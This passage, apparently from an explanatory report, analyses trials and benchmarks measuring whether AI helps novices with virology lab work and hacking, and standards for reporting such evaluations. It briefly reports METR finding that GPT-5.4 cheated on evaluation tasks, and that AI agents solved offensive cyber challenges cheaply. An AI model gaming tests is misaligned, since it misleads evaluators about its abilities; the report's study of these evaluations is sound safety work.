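Trials with people also go out of date quickly. RAND published its results in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer AI agents had solved all the same challenges, each in under an hour and for less than $20 in total. The agents worked from simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. Not every run started from scratch, because one agent built on progress that another had left on the target. The study had no new comparison group, but almost nobody in the original trial had completed the harder challenges in eight hours, even with a chatbot's help.

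## One laboratory trial and the headlines it could support

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested what novices could do in a laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it from late June to late August 2025 with 153 participants, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

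Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. They knew the goals but got no instructions. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus were the core tasks, because someone building a virus from its genetic sequence would need all three skills. The trial's primary outcome, its main measure of success, was the share of participants who completed all three.

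Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who tested their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before testing.

### Five results from the same people

Each of the following headlines would be faithful to a number in the trial.

| Possible headline | With AI | Internet only | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users no more likely to complete virus workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% | all three core tasks, everyone randomized |
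| AI's help with growing cells falls short of significance | 68.8% | 55.3% | one task, everyone randomized (P = 0.059) |
| AI significantly improves novices' cell growing | 79.7% | 62.5% | one task, regular attenders only (P = 0.025) |
| AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful in the lab | – | – | a statistical model of all five tasks, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 |
| AI users ahead at 21 of 22 steps | – | – | partial progress on four tasks |

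The P value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if P is below 0.05.

Hong and colleagues publicly registered their primary outcome before the trial began. Without this step, called preregistration, researchers could look at all five results and present the most striking one as the main finding. Testing many results also raises the chance of a false positive. If AI had no effect on any of four independent tasks, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one showed a "significant" benefit. Hong and colleagues did not correct for this on the individual tasks, arguing that each tests a distinct skill. A standard correction for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125, which even the result for regular attenders would not meet. They also tested only for a benefit from AI. Testing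 for harm as well would put the P value for regular attenders at about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

After registration, the team switched to a different statistical test because so few people had completed the core tasks. After the trial, it also cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to make the full amount. The researchers did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one side. But the lower threshold probably raised the success rates in both groups. It also made success easier for some people to reach than the task's official milestone, which was meant to mark the halfway point. Of the participants with AI, 14 succeeded at producing the virus but only 10 reached the milestone.

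### Everyone, or only those who kept coming

The two cell-growing results differ only in which participants they include. The first includes everyone who was randomized, including people who left early. The second includes only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early.

| Cell growing | With AI | Internet only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomized | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 13.6 points |
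| Regular attenders | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 17.2 points |

Applying this standard removed 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group. Only two of those removed from each group had grown the cells, so both success rates rose and the gap between them widened.

Counting everyone is safer because randomization makes the full groups comparable. Suppose struggling participants tended to quit if they had only the internet but kept going if they had AI. The internet participants who stayed would then be stronger on average than the AI participants who stayed, and comparing only those people would understate the benefit of AI. Dropout was nearly equal in the two groups, which gives no sign of a large bias, although people in each group may have left for different reasons.

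Participants who attended regularly may be a better guide to what a persistent attacker could do, but attendance doesn't measure AI use. A participant counted as having used the assigned tools after just one recorded interaction in eight weeks, even if it was a web search. AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a definition based on use, such as using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks.

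### Nine people decided the main result

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18 and supported the opposite headline.

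Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to succeed. Their pilot work suggested that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. They had designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% in the share of participants completing the core tasks. They calculated that, at the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. It would have needed roughly 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

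As in RAND's hacking trial, "no significant difference" therefore does not mean "no effect". The P value of 0.759 for the main result also does not mean a 76% chance that AI is useless.

The trial still showed that, under these conditions, AI from mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to complete the core tasks. The interval for the effect of AI runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which just includes a doubling from 6.6% but excludes the 21.6-point gain that the trial was designed to detect.

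Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus task, so the primary outcome depended on how many people both produced the virus and assembled the DNA. With AI, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. Without AI, nine produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA and five did both. The AI group was slightly behind on the primary outcome, even though more of its participants produced the virus, because fewer of them happened to assemble the DNA as well.

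A headline saying that one novice in 20 built a virus from scratch would be wrong. Even the participants who completed all three tasks worked on them separately, were given the DNA needed for the virus task, and did not have to buy equipment or find materials.

### The model and the step count

Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combined evidence from all five tasks. The model pulls the estimated effect for each task towards the average across tasks, which changes the estimate most where few people succeeded. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, so the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the core tasks, even though the observed ratio was 0.79. The 1.42 in the headline is the model's prediction for a new task of the same general kind, with an estimated 85.5% chance that AI helps on such a task.

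This is a reasonable way to use limited data, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results, and it assumes that results on each of the five tasks are informative about the others. Summaries of the trial may also leave unclear which interval they are giving. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written for general readers, reports completion rates of 5% and 7%, followed by a probable range for the uplift of 0.69 to 2.4 times. That range matches the model's estimate, and the interval calculated directly from the completion rates is much wider.

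The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. The same people appear at every step, and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so if more people in one group start a task, that group may stay ahead all the way through. If the steps were 22 independent coin tosses, a result at least that lopsided in AI's favour would happen about once in 180,000 tries. Four tosses, one for each task, would be a closer comparison. Hong and colleagues modelled progress through the steps and estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

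The count also depends on how the researchers divided the tasks. One step in the virus task required more than 5% of the cells to show a sign of success, whereas the preregistered milestone required more than 25%. Ten people in each group reached that milestone, but the AI group was slightly larger, so its success rate was slightly lower. Using the 25% threshold instead would have made the count 20 of 22. Active Site's summary gives another count, 16 of 17.

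AI did seem to speed up one task, growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average, and they typically needed three attempts instead of four.

### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not yet know the results to predict the primary outcome. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

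| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The virologists overestimated the novices the most, but they expected less help from AI than the superforecasters did when that help is measured as a ratio. Whether they were the worst forecasters of uplift therefore depends on the measure, and with only 17 virologists the ranking is uncertain. The median forecast of a 15-point gain is well outside the trial's interval, so chance in a small trial can't easily explain the error.

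Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the results and 0.2% afterwards. One could report that experts cut their risk estimate by a third, or by a tenth of a percentage point. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their own counts only 26 of the 65 who answered the second survey did so, while 30 left their estimate unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not have caused all of the changes.

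A small revision makes sense because the outbreak question includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. But the forecasters did consider the trial relevant. When they were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. Once they knew the 2025 result, they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

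### Reassurance about novices, and its limits

The trial is fairly reassuring about one kind of person, a beginner working alone with a mid-2025 chatbot. The participants differed from the general public in that most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, on a scale where the population average is 100. They had a stocked laboratory, and those with AI used models without safety classifiers, but about 95% of the AI group still failed to complete the core tasks.

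One objection is that the AI group used the models badly. Participants in that group had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, acknowledged in a post for METR (2026) that the trial might understate real-world uplift, both for this reason and because others could build useful tools around the models over time.

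The data only weakly support this objection. Participants who used more tokens or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's confidence in its models fell between the second and eighth weeks.

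Another objection is that trained people are the greater worry. A biologist knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so a model might help biologists do something dangerous long before it could help beginners do the same. There are far more beginners than biologists, but most of them would need much more help. The trial tested only beginners, so it can't show which group matters more. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though these will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

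A laboratory trial doesn't necessarily cost more than a written test. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But the trial took four people more than a year, and the models kept changing during that time. Righetti suggests running a trial about every six months to check whether the written tests still predict anything useful.

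### Wrong advice

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the AI had often given bad advice. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Bad advice may therefore help explain the trial's result, along with the more obvious explanation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words.

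To begin that task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them, which they could do at a computer without any manual skill. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces, and 12 of the group went on to complete the task. Most of the others seemed to have failed in the lab work.

But many of them had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded.

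| Denominator for the 12 successes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the AI group (77) | 16% |
| Those recorded as requesting the right pieces (56) | 21% |
| Those who used the right pieces and method (29) | 41% |

Rodriguez and colleagues present the 41% as an upper estimate of success at the hands-on stage. People who made the right choices may also have been better at lab work, so giving everyone correct advice might not have raised the others to 41%. These figures cover only the AI group, so they help explain its failures but do not measure uplift.

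If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, the result may soon be out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the newer models.

### The Los Alamos pilot

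An earlier and much smaller trial shows how easily the choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein over three days. None had done this kind of work before. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could try once more.

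| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

The headline "AI triples novices' success in the lab" would accurately report the top row. But if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success rates in both groups.

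Romero-Severson and colleagues did not claim a significant effect. They doubt that such trials should aim for one, because people vary too much and large samples are too expensive. They would rather record in detail where AI helps or misleads. In early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift stands out. The risk is that almost nobody will complete them with AI either, as happened with the core tasks in the Active Site trial. Their other suggestion handles this problem better. They would split the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that a trial can detect help with each part.

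### Why large written gains did not carry over

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 on written and computer-based tasks. The same multiplier would have raised completion of the core laboratory tasks from 6.6% to about 23%, far above what the Active Site trial's interval allows. Both studies used models such as o3, so different generations of AI can't explain the gap. The two results are compatible because laboratory work demands different things from written and computer-based tasks.

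A written question states the problem and the relevant facts, usually in an expert's words. A beginner at the bench may not notice the problem, and may leave out the one detail the model needs when asking for help. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants often lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question.

Laboratory work, like an attack on a cyber range, requires many steps to succeed in a row. Suppose a project required solving three independent problems as hard as those on the Virology Capabilities Test, where novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. The chance of solving all three would rise more than a hundredfold, from about 0.01% to 2%, but in a group of 77 people with AI, only one or two would be expected to succeed.

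"Tacit knowledge", which includes manual skill, covers abilities that vary greatly in difficulty. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that people can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. The trial partly supports these estimates. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, without a teacher or AI. Far fewer managed the DNA and virus tasks, so whether someone can learn one technique is a poor predictor of whether they can complete a longer project.

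Automation could make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some breakdowns, and its developers did not measure how much it would help a beginner. But someone using such a laboratory would need less of the bench skill that the Active Site participants spent eight weeks trying to learn.

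## What reporting standards ask evaluators to disclose

Hong and colleagues published enough about their laboratory trial for readers to work out that its main result depended on nine people. Developers' reports on biology tests often leave out simpler facts, sometimes even the number of questions. Several groups have written standards for what such reports should contain.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Its eight authors included researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and GovAI, an AI governance research group. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. SecureBio makes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), so it has an interest in how companies report their scores on it.

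STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | who might misuse the model, which scores would show that it has or lacks a dangerous ability, an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | number of questions, answer format, who wrote the answer key, how far graders agree |
| Model elicitation (how testers draw out the model's best performance) | 3 | model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and budget |
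| Model performance | 3 | average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | number and qualifications of the human experts, their scores, their time limit |
| Results interpretation | 5 | the conclusion, what would have changed it, time between results and release, disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. A developer that ran 34 of a benchmark's 40 tasks would get half a point for reporting that it ran 34. To get the full point, it would also have to report that the benchmark has 40 tasks and explain how it chose the 34.

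A typical test would have to meet at most 23 of the 28 criteria, because some apply only under certain conditions. Three apply only if people grade the answers, three only if an AI model does, three only if there is a human baseline, and two only if there isn't. A multiple-choice test with no human baseline would have to meet at most 19, because neither set of grading criteria applies.

STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well. It also gives no credit for information published elsewhere, such as the expert scores in a benchmark's original paper, unless the developer repeats it in its own report. A low mark therefore doesn't always mean that the information is unavailable.

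STREAM asks whether the example question is typical in difficulty, but not how many tasks were easy or hard, or how the model scored on each kind. A developer could therefore meet every criterion and still publish a single average, which for the invented hacking model could be 55.5% or 27% depending on the mix of easy and hard tasks. STREAM also asks evaluators how many runs they did, but not how many they discarded.

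### Three developers' reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports had come out that spring, before STREAM existed.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
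| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its best result) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | virology test and Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (its best results) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

Reed and colleagues also scored each criterion by its best treatment in any of the three reports. On that basis, developers had met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, eight of them fully. No single report did this well. The result is 70% if partly met criteria count in full, 35% if they don't count, and 52% if they count as half, as they do in STREAM.

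The developers could have filled many of the gaps by adopting one another's reporting practices. All three reported results on versions of the VCT, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores.

Some omissions changed what readers would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the VCT with one correct option per question, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio tested both models on the harder, all-or-nothing version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but readers couldn't tell that the format might be hiding an improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned the difference at the time.

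Reed and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they added expert scores to Google's chart to show why human baselines matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro then appeared to beat experts on three of six tests and roughly match them on the others. But on the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had, as Reed and colleagues disclose under the chart. The mismatch shows how difficult it can be for outsiders to add a missing baseline afterwards.

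None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They lacked, among other things, an example question, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

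All three auditors had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might grade some items differently. Two of them graded most tests independently, and they invited the companies to challenge the results. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so typical reporting in early 2025 was probably worse. The audit is weak evidence of how companies report now, and nobody appears to have published another STREAM audit. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' tests but doesn't use STREAM's criteria.

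*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on AI benchmarks in general. It found that 96.5% of the model and benchmark combinations lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. A percentage this high is possible even when many settings are reported. If evaluators reported each of five settings half the time, independently of the others, 97% of results would still lack at least one. But other figures confirm that reporting is poor. Where a developer and an outsider had both published a result, the developers had reported none of these settings and the outsiders had reported 16.6% of them.

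Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs had scores from only one party, so readers usually have no second score to check against. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. These cases were a small minority of all results and may not be typical, because people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first score.

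### Results that did not support the conclusions

Critics made the more basic complaint that the results in developers' 2025 reports often did not support the conclusions. On the four biology tests OpenAI reported for o3, the model did well on one that was nearly saturated and matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and did not explain what scores would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous capabilities in this area, but the scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison.

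Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three cyber ranges but didn't say how much better, although the older model had already passed two of them. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. A reader who saw only the first score could have thought the model could barely do the task.

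OpenAI's cautious reading of o3 may be right, even though the company explained it poorly. The result of the Active Site trial fits that reading better than the model's scores on written tests do. But readers of the o3 report could not tell whether OpenAI had good reasons for its conclusion or had simply moved the threshold.

None of the three companies appears to have published a point-by-point reply. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" internally and that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. They accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They would still like developers to list publicly, before testing, which results would indicate a higher risk, even if the developers later revise the list.

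McCaslin and colleagues give an example of such a rule, in which an imaginary company raises its model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The company sends the rule to the British and American government institutes before testing, so it can't quietly change the rule after seeing the scores.

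OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluators state what claim a test is meant to support, since measuring a model's highest ability requires a different setup from comparing two models fairly. It also recommends that they report how cheating, refusals and broken tasks affected the score. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, for example, the time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

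The playbook also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If attempts are independent, this is the cost of one run divided by the success rate. At $85 per run, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs $1,700 per success. A criminal might find that cheap, even though a 5% success rate looks low.

### How the other standards compare

The other standards have different purposes, so they call for different disclosures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by who should see it. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations to which it belongs. As SecureBio applies it, AEF-1 mainly protects evaluators' independence. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, ISED, offers general principles.

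In the table below, "yes" means a document asks evaluators to publish the item, and "partly" means it asks for only some of the item or asks only in general terms.

| Item | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum | AEF-1 at SecureBio | ISED | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | yes | partly | no | partly | no |
| Mix of easy and hard tasks | partly | no | no | partly | partly |
| How evaluators selected the tasks | partly | no | no | partly | no |
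| What counts as success | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Dropped runs | partly | no | no | no | partly |
| Budget and tools | yes | trusted experts only | partly | partly | yes |
| Safeguards | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes |
| Comparison group | yes | yes | no | partly | partly |
| Uncertainty | yes | partly | no | yes | no |
| Result that would have changed the decision | yes | no | no | no | no |

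None of the five explicitly asks for a score at each level of difficulty. Dropped runs also get little attention. STREAM and OpenAI ask about refusals, and OpenAI also asks about cheating, but neither clearly requires an evaluator to disclose a run that crashed. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed format for research on AI agents, would have evaluators record the rule they used to calculate each published number and list what that rule left out. Readers could then see whether a score of 100% meant 12 runs out of 12 or 11 out of 11 with one excluded.

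The AEF-1 column understates how much SecureBio discloses. AEF-1 requires SecureBio to name the tests, settings and model versions it used, to disclose its funding and whether it had enough access to the model, and to give enough detail for readers to interpret the results. SecureBio's reports also contain several items that AEF-1 doesn't list, such as comparisons with experts.

Evaluations marked "yes" for reporting uncertainty can measure different kinds of it. SecureBio gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a VCT score of 52.0% ± 0.3%, based on at least ten passes through the test. The margin almost certainly covers only the variation between passes. If the model's success rate varied across the 322 questions with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, a different set of similar questions could easily move the score by 4.4 points in either direction. STREAM lets evaluators choose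 which measure to report. ISED asks for the wider interval, which reflects the choice of questions. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

Governments have also written guidance on how to run tests. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union produced the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to check that a benchmark has enough questions and a suitable range of difficulty, and to record each change they make to the test procedure. But it covers only automatically graded tests and does not explain how to interpret results. It also excludes uplift studies and refers readers elsewhere for tests of AI agents, so it gives little direct help with the best-known figures, such as the 4.16 or the results from cyber ranges.

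The network's document builds on an American draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until the end of March 2026. In response, researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. A separate NIST report, announced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can mix up different meanings of performance and misstate uncertainty.

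Biology evaluators are still working out how to compare their results. In August 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published the plan for a working group on the problem. NTI (2026) treats a result as the performance of a particular AI system under a particular procedure. On this view, "GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%" is incomplete without the prompts, tools, safeguards and tasks that produced the score.

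### Proposals for uplift studies

STREAM's criteria don't fully cover trials with human participants, but McCaslin and colleagues provisionally advise evaluators to describe how they recruited participants, what they did to stop the comparison group from using AI, and how much training and experience with AI the participants had.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, go further and recommend three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They would report two ratios,

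$$U = \frac{\text{people with AI}}{\text{people alone}}, \qquad S = \frac{\text{people with AI}}{\max(\text{people alone},\ \text{AI alone})}$$

The first measures uplift, and the second, $S$, shows whether people and AI together do better than either does alone. On the molecular biology test that Zhang and colleagues used, the best model alone scored almost twice as much as novices with AI, so $S$ was at most 0.51. A report that gave only the uplift would not show that the model did better without the novices.

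Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to report uplift as a ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units, which they think allows comparisons between different kinds of task. But readers would still need the comparison group's success rate to interpret it. The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody in the comparison group succeeds. They would treat an infinite ratio as a sign that AI had given people an entirely new ability, which deserves "the highest level of scrutiny", but in a small trial it could easily be luck. If 10% of people can do a task without AI, a comparison group of ten will contain no successes about 35% of the time.

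Their statistical advice is more convincing. Since overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, they want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, for example a fivefold increase. The number of people needed depends heavily on the starting rate. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 33% would take about 53 people per group, while a rise from 1% to 5% would take about 470.

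They also want researchers who find no significant difference to test whether their data rule out a dangerous one. The Active Site trial's data, for example, rule out a fivefold increase in completing the core tasks, but not a doubling.

### Legal duties

The laws are less specific than STREAM about numbers. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the score reflects the model's ability, not a fault in the test), external validity (the score holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can get the same result).

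Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. STREAM requires only one example, which doesn't have to be chosen at random. Developers must also explain what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for accepting the risk. The public may get only a summary of the report.

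California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, puts more emphasis on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may remove information to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The law doesn't require a task count, an error bar or a comparison group. A developer could apparently comply with a summary that gave one average score and a conclusion, if neither was misleading.

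### Secrecy

One objection to fuller reporting is that the details could help attackers. For example, publishing a working jailbreak or a list of the steps on which a model gave good advice would save an attacker some work.

The Frontier Model Forum proposes dividing information into three tiers. The public would get the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted experts would also get the full description of the threat, the detailed methods and the techniques for improving the model's performance. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets would stay with the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, the government. ISED proposes a similar division between the public, trusted organisations and developers.

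Most items in the comparison table could safely go in the public tier. An attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing that a test had 60 questions, that two runs crashed or that the margin of error was nine points. The account of how testers drew out a model's best performance is more sensitive, and the forum's experts disagreed about whether to publish it. The forum suggests one possible compromise, which is to publish the number of hours spent on this work without describing the techniques. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold sensitive details if an independent body sees them and confirms in the report that the work was sound.

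The forum also allows disclosure to depend on the result. It reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish only the overall risk level. But readers may then come to treat a sudden lack of detail as a sign of danger. Developers could avoid this by deciding before the test which basic numbers to publish regardless of the result.

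Outside review can compensate for some secrecy, but only if the developer doesn't control what the reviewer publishes. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before publication, but doesn't let them remove results for being unfavourable. It also says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. SecureBio accepts payment for some assessments, but never payment that depends on the results. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business may still feel some pressure, which is a good reason to disclose the funding.

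The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise. For example, CAISI, the American government's testing body, reviewed Z.ai's model GLM-5.2. It printed Z.ai's claim that the model fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding next to its own finding that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The two statements don't directly contradict each other, since one covers only coding. However, reviewers with deep access could leak what they see, so wider access needs its own security measures.

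### Leaked questions and limited time

Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well by remembering the answers. This is a good reason not to publish a whole test, but a weak reason to withhold a single example, because one leaked question out of 322 can raise a score by at most 0.3 percentage points. A leak can raise the score more in a small set of long tasks, where each task counts for much more of the total.

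ISED recommends keeping a large part of each test private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. SecureBio does this regularly, and gives developers only overall scores so that they can't tell which questions their model got wrong and train it on those. NIST has launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the programme was starting with only a few datasets and tasks.

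The remaining objection is that reporting takes time when a company is hurrying to release a model. McCaslin and colleagues found that they could answer many of their criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a template. Reuel and colleagues are more pessimistic about forms, which they say evaluators have rarely adopted. They prefer to collect the information automatically from test records and existing documents. That should work well for token limits and the number of runs, but software can't determine afterwards what result would have changed a company's decision.

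Evaluators have not settled how standardised reports should be. AISI lists the flexibility of report templates among the questions the network of government institutes still has to resolve. A rigid template could suit a multiple-choice test but make little sense for a 15-hour attack on a simulated network.

Some of the time pressure is also self-imposed. STREAM asks developers to report how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release, because some staff have had only days or even hours. A company too rushed to record how many questions it used in a test probably also had little time to consider the results.

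## How a summary for non-experts could be worded

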